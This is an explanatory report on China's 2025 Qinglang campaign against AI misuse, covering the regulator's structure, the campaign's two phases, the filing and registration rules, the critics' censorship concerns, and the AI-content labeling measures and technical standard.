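# China's 2025 Qinglang campaign against the misuse of AI

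## What was the campaign, and which rules did it enforce?

On 30 April 2025 China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announced a three-month national campaign against the misuse of artificial intelligence. It was part of Qinglang ("Clear and Bright"), the CAC's yearly series of drives against particular kinds of online content and conduct. The first of its two phases dealt with AI tools and the companies that offer them, including services that had skipped the state's registration procedures and apps that clone voices without consent. The second dealt with what people made and posted with such tools, such as rumors, pornography and impersonations. The campaign's stated aims were to standardize AI services, promote the industry's "healthy and orderly development" and protect citizens' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration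 of China deployed special campaign "Clear and Bright"*.

The campaign enforced duties that companies and users already had, many of them under two sets of rules from 2023. It created no new law, but for three months regulators and platforms gave those duties priority over other work.

### One regulator, two names

The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the CAC are the Party and state names of one body, and reports of the campaign's launch differ in which name they use. Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) attributes the circular to the Office, while China Daily (2025) describes a campaign led by the CAC.

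DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces the history of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up an office to manage online content and punish website violations. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a new Communist Party group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, and took its current English name. A 2018 restructuring upgraded the Party group to a commission and listed the CAC under the Party's Central Committee, outside the State Council system. The arrangement is officially called "a single institution with two nameplates".

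The CAC issues binding rules under its state name and typically uses that name for punitive orders too, such as the US$1.2 billion fine it imposed on the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2022. It released the AI campaign's circular under its Party name, as well as the first-phase totals reported in June by Jiang (2025) in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. The split affects accountability because Chinese law requires administrative agencies to disclose information and follow set procedures. DigiChina found that the CAC only partly met those obligations. For example, it published no annual disclosure report and no account of its internal structure.

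Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the national CAC mainly sets rules and leaves the vast majority of enforcement to local offices of varying competence. The strongest offices are in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

### How a special campaign runs

A special campaign starts with a notice from the central authorities that lists problems and assigns work. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022) translates an unusually detailed example, the CAC's instructions to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees for a drive on recommendation algorithms that ran from April to early December 2022. Companies first had to inspect themselves against the CAC's recent rules on algorithms. Joint central and provincial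 teams then visited some of the companies, and local offices could check others in their own region. Inspectors were to report faults to the company and set a deadline for fixing them, and violations were to be punished under the existing rules. Offices also had to press companies to file their algorithms with the regulator.

The 2025 campaign followed the same pattern. The CAC told local offices to tighten inspections of platforms. The Shanghai office directed companies including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD to remove unauthorized AI products and content, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Xiaohongshu and Bilibili opened channels for users to report harmful AI material. The platforms therefore do much of the removal, and the regulator adds up the results and publishes them.

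The CAC regularly announces totals like these. In spring 2023 it ran a drive against accounts posing as news organizations, some of which used AI-generated anchors in fake studios. After little more than a month, it announced that it had removed 107,000 accounts and 835,000 pieces of fake news since 6 April, the Taipei Times reported. AI was a side issue in that drive but a central one in the CAC's Qinglang plan for 2025, published that February. The plan, which China Daily carried, promised closer oversight of AI-generated content, enforcement of labeling, and penalties for using AI to spread misinformation or to run an "internet water army" of paid or automated commenters. Its other, more familiar priorities were misinformation from influencers, malicious marketing in short videos, rumors that hurt businesses, and the protection of minors. The April announcement carried out this plan, which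 companies had been able to read two months earlier.

It is less certain how far such a plan reaches below the big cities. Zhang, Xu and Liu (2024), in *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, spent three months in 2022 inside a county-level cyberspace office in eastern China. It had seven formal employees for a district of more than half a million people, and was supposed to monitor over 60 social media platforms. The staff coped by hiring a private monitoring service, borrowing personnel and organizing mass complaints against posts they wanted removed. The local Party committee controlled their budget and promotions, so they tended to deal with criticism of local government first. One office cannot represent the whole country, and the large AI companies mostly answer to better-equipped offices. Still, seven people with little technical training probably could not audit an AI developer, which may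 be one reason campaigns rely so heavily on platforms.

### The rules already in force

The older of the two rulebooks is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), usually called the deep synthesis provisions in English. The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) issued them with the industry and public security ministries in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The term covers chatbots and writing tools as well as deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice.

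Article 14 requires providers of tools that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The provider does not have to collect the consent itself or check that the user has it, so the duty is narrower than press summaries suggest.

Articles 16 to 18 deal with labels, in two layers. Providers must add a technical mark to everything their service generates or edits, in a form that does not interfere with use, and keep logs. Where the public might be confused or misled, they must also add a conspicuous label. This second duty applies to services such as:

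- dialogue or writing that simulates a human author
- synthetic or imitated voices
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces
- immersive realistic scenes

Other deep synthesis services only have to offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks. These duties had been in force for more than two years when the campaign began. The more detailed Labeling Measures, issued in March 2025, took effect only on 1 September, after the campaign's three months were over.

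Providers must also verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and give the public a way to complain. App stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessment and filing, and refuse or remove those that break the rules. The provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers violations to existing laws, with heavier punishment for serious consequences and criminal liability where the conduct is a crime. Regulators who find a significant security risk can also order a provider to stop registering new users or suspend other services until it fixes the problem.

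The second rulebook is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Developers must take training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a filing before public release.

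The campaign's first-phase list, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign to "Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI"* (2025), includes unfiled services, cloning without consent, missing labels and training data that infringes others' rights. Each of these matches a duty just described. Parts of the second phase have a less precise legal basis. The deep synthesis provisions oblige providers to act on "illegal and harmful" information, and "harmful" covers material that no statute makes a crime. Regulators have considerable discretion over what counts as harmful, and campaign notices are one place where they announce their decisions.

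### Filing and registration

A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public either files or registers with the CAC. Model providers file, while registration is a lighter procedure for applications that run on a model another provider has already filed.

A service must file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", the term Chinese internet rules use for the ability to influence what many people think or do. A chatbot open to everyone will normally meet this test. The developer first assesses its own model by examining the training data and testing whether the system produces prohibited content, then submits the results to the cyberspace office of its province. That office reviews the documents and tests the model before passing the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied, it completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.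 For a large model, filing is therefore much more like getting approval before release than submitting a form.

Registration requires little of this. A company that connects its app to a filed model, typically through a programming interface, applies to the local office and names the model. The safety testing happened when the model's developer filed, so the office concentrates on the application.

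The deep synthesis provisions also require services that meet the public-opinion test to complete a separate, older filing for their algorithms. Providers must show the filing number prominently on their website or app, where app stores and inspectors can easily check it.

By 1 November 2025, the CAC had records of 611 filed generative AI services and 306 registered applications or functions, according to *互联网法治研究报告* (2025), a yearly review of internet law by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Both figures are cumulative, so they show the size of the regulated market three months after the campaign ended, but not how many companies filed or registered because of it. Shanghai accounted for a fair share, as TechNode reported in June that the city had 82 large models and 87 applications.

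### The argument over campaigns

*Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* (Zhou, 2022) offers an explanation for why China would run a campaign when it already had rules and offices to enforce them. Chinese officials depend more on their superiors' judgment than on fixed rules, so in ordinary times they avoid risk and are slow to report bad news. In so large a country, the centre gradually loses control. A campaign interrupts this routine by setting priorities for every level of government and shifting attention and resources to them. Zhou's cases include an eighteenth-century sorcery scare and Xi Jinping's anti-corruption drive. Zhou also argues that the Party's chain of command, which cuts across departments, makes such mobilization possible. This fits with the CAC's use of its Party name for the AI circular.

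The best evidence from a neighboring field, app privacy, supports the claim that such campaigns work quickly. Between 2019 and 2023 the industry ministry, with the CAC and two other agencies, ran four campaigns against apps that misused personal data. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2022 the ministry had reviewed over 3.22 million apps and had at least 3,000 removed from app stores. A company with a flagged app typically had five working days to fix it. By contrast, the paper cites an average of 294 days for the US Federal Trade Commission to complete an investigation. Of the 18 engineers interviewed for the paper, all of whom had worked through these campaigns, six felt that privacy-invading apps had become less common.

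The same interviews describe problems that the speed caused. Different app stores reached different verdicts on the same app. One engineer recalled that Bluetooth information was reclassified as personal data within a month, which put a compliant product in breach. Another described remotely switching off invasive features during review and switching them back on after approval, and called the practice widespread. The interviews can't establish how widespread it was, because they covered only 18 volunteers, recruited mostly from chat groups. AI providers could easily do the same, since they can also change a service's behavior from their own servers.

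Critics worry most about procedure. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Campaign-style law enforcement in China*, conclude from anti-crime campaigns that the method erodes the rule of law and produces serious procedural injustice. Their finding applies only partly to deleted posts, because criminal cases put people's liberty at stake. The China Media Project similarly calls Qinglang itself a symptom of "movement-style governance" that pushes agendas through from above instead of applying the law carefully. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy* found that platforms throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately during a later Qinglang campaign. One would expect this when platforms risk much more punishment for deleting too little than for deleting too much.

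The CAC has addressed some of this. CAICT notes that the CAC revised its enforcement procedures, with requirements for opening a case, gathering evidence and delivering a decision. But those protections apply only to formal cases. The deep synthesis provisions let a provider restrict or close a user's account under its own service agreement. A user who loses an account that way can appeal to the provider but has no regulator's decision to contest.

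It is harder to tell whether the effects last. Zhou expects campaigns to be short and intermittent, and to lose force as they become routine, because officials learn to handle them like any other task. Jing and colleagues describe a more continuous program, in which each privacy campaign kept the earlier requirements and added new ones, and some engineers came to accept the work as normal. The Qinglang series could fit either description. In April 2026 the CAC launched another campaign on AI content, this time for four months, and according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), inspectors would again check whether large models had complied with registration requirements.

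## What did the two phases target?

The campaign notice listed thirteen problems. The first phase targeted six involving AI tools and their providers and sellers, and the second targeted seven involving content and the accounts that published it.

The CAC called the first phase "source governance". Starting there makes practical sense because one face-swapping app can serve thousands of users, and platforms would have to keep deleting their videos for as long as the app stayed online. The first phase also pushed platforms to improve their detection of synthetic content, which they needed for the second. The CAC kept this order in 2026. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes a first phase on unfiled models, weak safety filters and missing labels, followed by a second on false information, impersonation and water armies. Source governance probably works less well for open-source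 models, because people can run them on their own computers, leaving the CAC no provider to inspect.

### Phase one: tools, sellers and providers

The first problem on the list, as translated by China IP Law Update, was illegal AI products. Some had skipped filing or registration. Others offered functions that break the law or offend public ethics, such as "one-click undressing", which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Others cloned or edited people's voices and faces without consent. The category therefore included unfiled chatbots that may have harmed nobody as well as undressing apps, which do harm even if their providers have filed.

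The CAC also targeted the trade around these products: tutorials on forging face-swapped videos and altered voices, sales of illegal "speech synthesizers" and "face-changing tools", and advertising for them. A seller or teacher could therefore break the rules without making a deepfake. But speech synthesis is also used in navigation apps and audiobooks, and the list contains no test for when a synthesizer becomes illegal. Local offices cut off marketing channels as well as pursuing the products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*.

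The campaign targeted developers who poorly managed their training data, the text, images and recordings from which a model learns. This included data that infringed intellectual property or privacy, false material scraped from the internet, data from illegal sources, and data that developers failed to check and clean regularly. These controls give writers and artists some protection, but they may also serve censorship. The 2023 rules on generative AI require "lawful sources", which Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) interprets as excluding anything the Chinese authorities censor. On that reading, a developer who removes "illegal" data may be removing banned history as well as pirated novels.

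The fourth problem was weak security controls. The CAC expected providers to review content, recognize what users are trying to get the model to do, and deal with accounts that break the rules, all on a scale that matched their business. Providers also had to assess their own security regularly. One example of weak controls is a social platform losing track of the automatic-reply bots connected to it. Such a bot may run on another company's model, so the platform can publish answers from a system it has never examined.

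The fifth problem, missing labels, involved both the services that generate content and the platforms that spread it. A service broke the rules if it added neither a visible label nor one embedded in the file, or if it gave users no way to add a visible one. A platform broke the rules if it made no effort to detect synthetic content and, as a result, false information misled the public.

The last item concerned question-and-answer services in medicine, finance and other sensitive areas, and services for minors. Its examples were "AI prescribing", "inducing investment" and "AI hallucinations", the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. It applied to companies that had registered their products with the CAC but skipped the extra checks their field required.

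### Phase two: content and accounts

The second list began with rumors. The CAC named invented stories about politics, public policy, people's livelihoods, international relations and emergencies, including made-up causes or details of a disaster and fake press conferences or news reports. It also named "malicious interpretations of major policies".

Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reports three easily checked AI rumors that the top internet authority singled out: that 5.2% of China's post-1980 generation had died, that Guangzhou had banned food delivery, and that a fruit vendor in Shandong had been fined 1.4 million yuan (about $195,000) for lacking a license. More official examples came out in June 2025, during the campaign. MLex's *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025) mentions false earthquake claims and invented data made to look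 like professional reports.

The CAC listed false information separately, although the two categories overlap a good deal. Most of the examples here are ways of creating a falsehood: splicing unrelated pictures and text into a half-true story, changing the time or place of an event, or presenting old news as new. The category also covers exaggerated or pseudo-scientific claims about finance, education, justice and medicine, as well as AI fortune-telling, which the CAC said deceives people and spreads superstition.

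The third problem was sexual and violent content. The sexual content ranged from fake nudes of real people to suggestive cartoon images, erotic stories and "dirty jokes". The violent content included blood, distorted bodies and "surreal monsters", a term that could describe a lot of ordinary horror and fantasy art.

Impersonation is the target closest to what most people mean by deepfake abuse. It covers fake experts, entrepreneurs and celebrities, often used to sell something, and criminals who imitate a victim's relatives or friends to commit fraud. It also covers the improper use of AI to "resurrect the dead" by recreating their faces, voices or mannerisms. The word "improper" suggests that some recreations may be acceptable, perhaps for a family's private memorial, but the CAC did not describe any.

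In a well-known case before the campaign, people used an imitation of the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, to complain about traffic jams, holiday schedules and gaming, sometimes with vulgar insults. The clips drew over 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Lei later raised the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation at the 2025 National People's Congress, China's legislature.

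The fifth problem was the online water army. The notice describes three techniques:

- "raising accounts", in which software registers social media accounts in bulk and runs them as if they belonged to real people
- content farms, which use AI to churn out near-identical articles or reword existing ones for traffic
- group-control software and social bots, which like, post and comment in bulk to push a topic onto a trending list

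The sixth problem again concerned AI services themselves. The CAC named counterfeit AI websites and apps, "shell" products that are little more than wrappers around something else, chat apps that offer sexual conversation, and writing tools that expand a trending search term into a finished article. A content farm can use such a tool to produce articles on events without any information beyond the headline.

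The seventh and shortest item was harm to minors. It covered apps that encourage addiction and apps that show harmful material even in minors' mode, a restricted setting for young users.

### Who answered for what

Several problems appear in both phases with different people responsible.

| Problem | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned faces and voices | Providers that clone without consent; sellers and teachers of illegal tools | Accounts that impersonate people |
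| Sexual content | Providers of "undressing" functions | Accounts that post the material; apps that offer sexual chat |
| False information | Developers with untrue training data; platforms that miss unlabeled content; medical and financial services without checks | Accounts that publish rumors or misleading edits |
| Promotion of illegal tools | Sellers, advertisers and makers of tutorials | Sellers and promoters again |
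| Harm to minors | Question-and-answer services without suitable controls | Apps that encourage addiction or show harmful content |

CGTN's *China launches crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reports that penalties in the second phase could fall on accounts, platforms and multi-channel networks, which are agencies that manage groups of online creators. If an agency's creator posts a fake video of a famous doctor selling pills, the toolmaker may be held responsible for cloning the doctor's face without consent, the creator for impersonation, and the agency and the platform for their part in spreading the video. This overlap helps the regulator, which can act against whichever of them it can find. It also means that large platforms could be penalized in both phases, for failing to detect synthetic content in the first and for carrying it in the second.

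### Victims, and items without one

Many items on the list protect specific people, such as a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her, a parent tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, or an author whose books a developer copied without permission. Few people would object to a regulator acting against these harms, whatever they think of Chinese internet policy.

Dirty jokes, surreal monsters and dull articles that resemble a hundred others have less obvious victims. One could argue that the rule on bulk posting protects people from distorted trending lists and that the rule on fortune-telling protects paying customers, but vulgarity is mostly a matter of taste.

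The wording on policy is the most troubling. Besides invented stories, the rumor item covers "arbitrary guesses" and malicious interpretations of major policies, neither of which has to be false. A guess about next year's pension rules can turn out to be right, and a hostile reading of a policy can be well founded. The requirement that AI be involved doesn't narrow the item much, because the deep synthesis provisions cover text as well as video. Even without a deepfake, a blogger who uses a chatbot to draft a critical post about the pension rules would arguably fall within it.

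### The censorship objection

David Bandurski, the director of the China Media Project, argues that special campaigns give officials broad discretion to pursue vaguely defined violations and make examples of people. He believes the campaigns are meant to create fear, because editors and platforms that don't know where the limits are will delete more than they have been asked to. The Jamestown Foundation similarly objects that categories used in the Qinglang series, such as "harmful information" and "malicious behaviors", are often subjective and open to political interpretation.

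The campaign also told platforms to improve their automatic detection, which is a worry because they already use such systems to remove political speech. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The recording was real, but according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), Chinese platforms suppressed discussion of it, and one user reported that a joke about immortality never reached the colleague it was meant for. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, not a neutral observer, and this example does not involve the systems that platforms built for the AI campaign. Still, software that recognizes a politician's face in a forgery can presumably recognize it in satire or genuine footage. Law adds that automatic censorship has limits, since users keep inventing coded language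 and human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

The best evidence for the objection is another two-month Qinglang campaign, which the CAC announced on 22 September 2025, less than two months after the AI campaign was due to end. It was directed against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions", and its four targets were hostility between groups, fear and anxiety, online violence, and excessive pessimism. The Independent reported that it covered even gloomy commentary on the slowing economy. State television's examples of unacceptable comments included "stay single and childless for peace of mind", according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*.

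Platforms banned several influencers within a week. Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser with 65 million followers, often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. Zhang lost every account on the first day of the drive and got them back a month later, and the authorities explained neither decision. In the first livestream after the ban, Zhang told viewers that every university major "has great potential", Jamestown Foundation found. Lan Zhanfei, a travel vlogger, also returned. Hu Chenfeng, who had divided consumers into "Apple people" and "Android people", was still banned when Index on Censorship wrote about the bans. A fourth influencer, known as Fangzhang, lost the right to post for cyberbullying two other bloggers, according to Global Voices.

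According to Global Voices, earlier crackdowns mostly dealt with challenges to the government or to socialist values, whereas this one covered opinions about work, marriage and how to live. In The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*, Bandurski traces the pessimism to worsening economic and social prospects and suggests that the leadership fears it might spread.

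The autumn drive shows that the CAC was willing to treat sincere opinions as an offense, using the same kind of campaign and the same word, "malicious", as in the AI campaign. The AI campaign's phrase about malicious readings of policy therefore deserves to be taken seriously. But the autumn drive also weakens one version of the objection, that deepfakes served as a pretext, because the CAC went after pessimism openly, without claiming that AI had written it. A more plausible criticism is that the AI campaign gave officials one more ground for removing political speech, while also providing a good deal of real protection against fraud and sexual abuse.

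### The official reply

Chinese officials present the campaign as protection for users and for the AI industry, and the CAC gave the same reasons for its 2026 campaign, according to China's State Council. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the head of the CAC's technology bureau also calls AI-made falsehoods a "common global challenge" and labeling a method that many countries agree on. This is a fair defense of the labeling item, but it does little to justify the item on interpreting policy.

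According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the harm from deepfakes goes beyond the people they depict, and sexually explicit fakes are only the most visible part of the problem. On this view, if false material circulates for long enough, people may come to trust an artificial picture of the world partly in place of the real one. If so, a regulator has good reason to act against fake disaster footage or mass-produced comments even when nobody can identify a victim. But the argument depends on the material being false or deceptive, so it can't justify removing a sincere opinion or a joke.

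Other officials openly link the misuse of AI to politics. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reported that in July 2025, during the campaign, the Ministry of State Security warned that malicious actors could use AI to fabricate disinformation and incite "ideological confrontation". A government that counts ideology as part of national security would consider policing political rumors a proper use of such a campaign. Critics agree that the campaign can be used this way, but they object to that aim.

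### What the wording settles

Some items leave little room for interpretation, such as whether a public model has completed its filing or whether an app offers an undressing function. The notice is also clear that people who sell or teach illegal tools can be targets, as can those who use them. The other items depend almost entirely on who interprets them. The list does not define "malicious" or "vulgar", and it makes no exception for satire, journalism or art. The impersonation item covers using AI to "spoof" public and historical figures, which would include much political comedy.

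The cases the CAC published from its 2026 campaign give some idea of how it applies such categories. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the CAC punished accounts for fake disaster and rescue scenes, public figures shown kissing or dancing suggestively, and videos of pregnant or fighting children. It also punished accounts that used AI to make versions of the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lurid plots. Punishing these adaptations is regulation of taste, which had no separate item in the 2025 list.

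The CAC describes none of these cases as criticism of government policy, although one includes invented stories about "hot" social topics. This is weak evidence that the campaign left political speech alone, because the CAC chose which cases to publish. It also masked part of every account name and did not reproduce the posts, so outsiders cannot find them and judge whether a story was false or merely unwelcome.

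## How did the campaign prepare for the AI labeling rules?

The three-month campaign ran after China published its new labeling rules but before they took effect. The CAC used it to enforce older labeling duties and press companies to build the systems that the new rules would require.

The new rules consist of the Labeling Measures and a mandatory technical standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), dated 7 March and published a week later, contains the Measures, which the agency issued with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is the technical standard, usually known by its number, GB 45438-2025. It came out on 28 February and covers details such as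 the size of a label and the format of the data inside a file.

Both took effect on 1 September 2025, so companies had almost six months to prepare. The campaign began on 30 April and lasted about three months, ending about a month before the rules took effect.

### What inspectors could enforce before September

Missing labels were on the campaign's list in April, four months before anyone could enforce the Labeling Measures. This was possible because China already had several labeling rules. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces three of them:

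- Since January 2020, inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality has needed a prominent label.
- Since March 2022, a platform that recommends content by algorithm and finds synthetic material without a prominent label has had to add one before spreading it further.
- Since January 2023, the deep synthesis provisions have required AI providers to add technical marks and, in some cases, conspicuous labels.

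In May 2025, an inspector could order a face-swapping app to label its videos, or act against a platform that knowingly left a fake clip unlabeled. But the inspector could not yet object that a label was too small, that a file lacked a particular data field, or that a platform had failed to read another company's metadata (descriptive data stored inside a file).

The campaign had a weaker basis for criticizing platforms that made no effort to detect synthetic content. The 2022 rule required a label only once a platform had found such content. It also required platforms to keep a library of features for recognizing illegal and undesirable information, but an unlabeled AI video isn't necessarily illegal or undesirable. The campaign was arguably asking platforms to start detecting synthetic content before that duty became explicit in September.

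Even the state press sometimes overlooks the older rules. In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of a "new Maybach", and old friends called to ask for loans. The 2020 rule already required him to label the video, and the deep synthesis provisions probably did too, but Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) suggests that the law would have required a label only if he had posted it a month later. The labeling rules that took effect in September added a procedure, under which Wang would have had to declare the video through the platform's labeling function and the platform would have had to check the file for a hidden mark.

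### Labels that people can see or hear

The Labeling Measures, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require AI providers to add explicit labels in the situations already listed in the deep synthesis provisions, where the public might be confused or misled. If users can download or export the content, the file must also contain the label.

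OCPL points out that the rules don't clearly define what counts as confusing. An annex to the standard defines it broadly, listing text-to-image tools, music generators, text-to-video tools and any other service that can generate or significantly alter information. The annex is not binding, but a company that followed it would label nearly everything.

The standard specifies the appearance of labels much more exactly. The table follows the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

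| Medium | Form of the explicit label | Where it goes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A written notice, or "AI" in superscript | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear font and color |
| Image | A written notice | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or a short-long-short-short rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
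| Video | A written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later on | The same 5% minimum, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | A written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later on | The same 5% minimum |
| Chat and similar interfaces | A written notice | Next to the content, or elsewhere on the screen | Displayed continuously |

Written and spoken notices must identify the content as generated or synthesized by AI. The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI", which listeners who don't know Morse code presumably won't recognize.

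### The record inside the file

Implicit labels apply more widely, because providers must put one in the metadata of every file they generate, even if no one could mistake the content for something real.

The standard requires a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). Its "Label" value is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if it is suspected to be. "ContentProducer" identifies the AI service, and "ProduceID" is the service's number for the item. "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID" record the same details for the platform that distributes it. The AI service fills in these last two with its own details when it creates the file, and a platform adds its own information when it publishes the file. Since a file may keep only one copy of the record, a video that has passed through several platforms would presumably show only the latest platform.

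Two reserved fields can hold security information. An AI service could use one for a digital signature, which would help expose a forged record, but the standard doesn't require this. It also doesn't require a digital watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound, although the Labeling Measures encourage providers to add one. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that the embedded marks must survive compression and conversion to other formats, but Geopolitechs' translation of the standard contains no such requirement. The lack of one matters a great deal when people edit and repost files.

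### How platforms sort what users upload

A platform must check the metadata of what its users upload. The notice it then displays depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects as much.

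In all three cases the platform also records its own name and a content number in the file. A user's declaration counts for less than metadata because people can declare things wrongly and the platform has no other evidence. An AI-generated video goes up without a notice if it has no metadata, the user doesn't declare it, and the platform detects no traces of AI. OCPL identifies this as the main gap in the system, because the rules set no measurable standard for how well a platform must detect AI content.

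App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labeling materials. AI providers must submit similar materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. Users who publish AI content must declare it and apply the platform's label.

### Exceptions and penalties

Providers may supply content without an explicit label if a user asks for it. They must first explain in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labeling it, and they must keep a log for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file. This helps, for example, an illustrator who is happy to disclose the use of AI but doesn't want writing across the artwork.

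Some companies use this exception to sell output without watermarks. According to OCPL, ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina watermarks output for free users but not for paying users. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves out watermarks by default. It doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

The Labeling Measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label. The deep synthesis provisions already prohibited removal, but the Measures also ban supplying tools or services for it. This gives regulators a clearer case against sellers of watermark removers, though they may still have to show malice, since people also crop pictures for innocent reasons.

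The Labeling Measures contain no penalties, and Article 13 leaves violations to the responsible agencies under other laws and regulations. When the CAC penalized three apps in April 2026, it cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 generative AI rules alongside the labeling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xiong puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) but doesn't name the law that sets it. Experts Xinhua consulted in early 2026 were still asking for clearer penalties.

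### Labeling work during the campaign

The official account of the first phase describes labeling as still in progress. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) mentions efforts to "accelerate the implementation" of the rules and pressure on platforms to strengthen their technical safeguards.

Shanghai did the most to prepare, piloting the labeling requirements during the first phase, according to Digital Policy Alert. Xiong reports that the city pushed more than 400 companies to comply. It also launched what KrASIA's *Shanghai cracks down on AI misuse* calls China's first alliance for labeling AI-generated content. Beijing worked on a system in which users mark content and platforms verify it, much as the Labeling Measures require.

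According to Digital Policy Alert, Alibaba, Kuaishou and MiniMax made progress on metadata labeling. Xiong reports that Alibaba and Kuaishou were deploying systems to read and write the labels. Even if MiniMax labels a video correctly, viewers on Kuaishou will see no notice unless Kuaishou's software checks the same metadata field and can interpret it. Video platforms also had to deal with files that had no metadata label. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ran attack simulations in which one team tried to get past its detection systems and a second team tried to stop them.

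These accounts come mostly from the authorities and the companies, and they describe activity without giving the share of files that were correctly labeled before and after. The companies faced a legal deadline, so they would have had to do much of this work without a campaign. The campaign may well have made them start sooner, because it gave local offices a reason to ask about labels in May, when a busy company might otherwise have waited until August.

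On 22 August, about three weeks after the campaign was due to end, MLex's *Chinese regulator tells Shanghai AI companies, key platforms to enforce AI-content labeling* (2025) reported that the city's regulator had told more than 110 companies, including Xiaohongshu and the company behind MiniMax, to comply with the labeling rules. The regulator pressed them on technical standards and on coordination between the firms that make content and those that distribute it. This could have been a routine reminder, but no company could achieve that coordination alone.

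Users learned late about their own duties under the rules. According to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025), Douyin told creators in August to declare their use of AI, and Xiaohongshu published a three-step guide to tagging posts.

### One fake video, from tool to viewer

In December, People's Daily Online (2025) described a widely shared video in which a well-known athlete seemed to offer discounts on 300 crates of eggs from the athlete's hometown. AI had generated this video and others from the same account. One product link associated with the video showed more than 47,000 units sold.

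The article doesn't give the video's date or the tool used to make it. Such clips existed before September. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scandal* (2025) recorded in August that people had cloned the voices of Olympic athletes to sell products. If the egg video dates from that summer, the older rules already required a label. Under the rules in force since September, it should have received labels at several points.

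The rules apply first to the AI tool, which should have put a written notice in the opening frame for at least two seconds. In a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide, the letters would have to be at least 54 pixels high. The tool should also have written a record into the file, with "Label" set to 1, the tool's name and a number for the video. If the seller had asked for a copy without the written notice, the tool could legally have left it out, but it would still have had to include the record.

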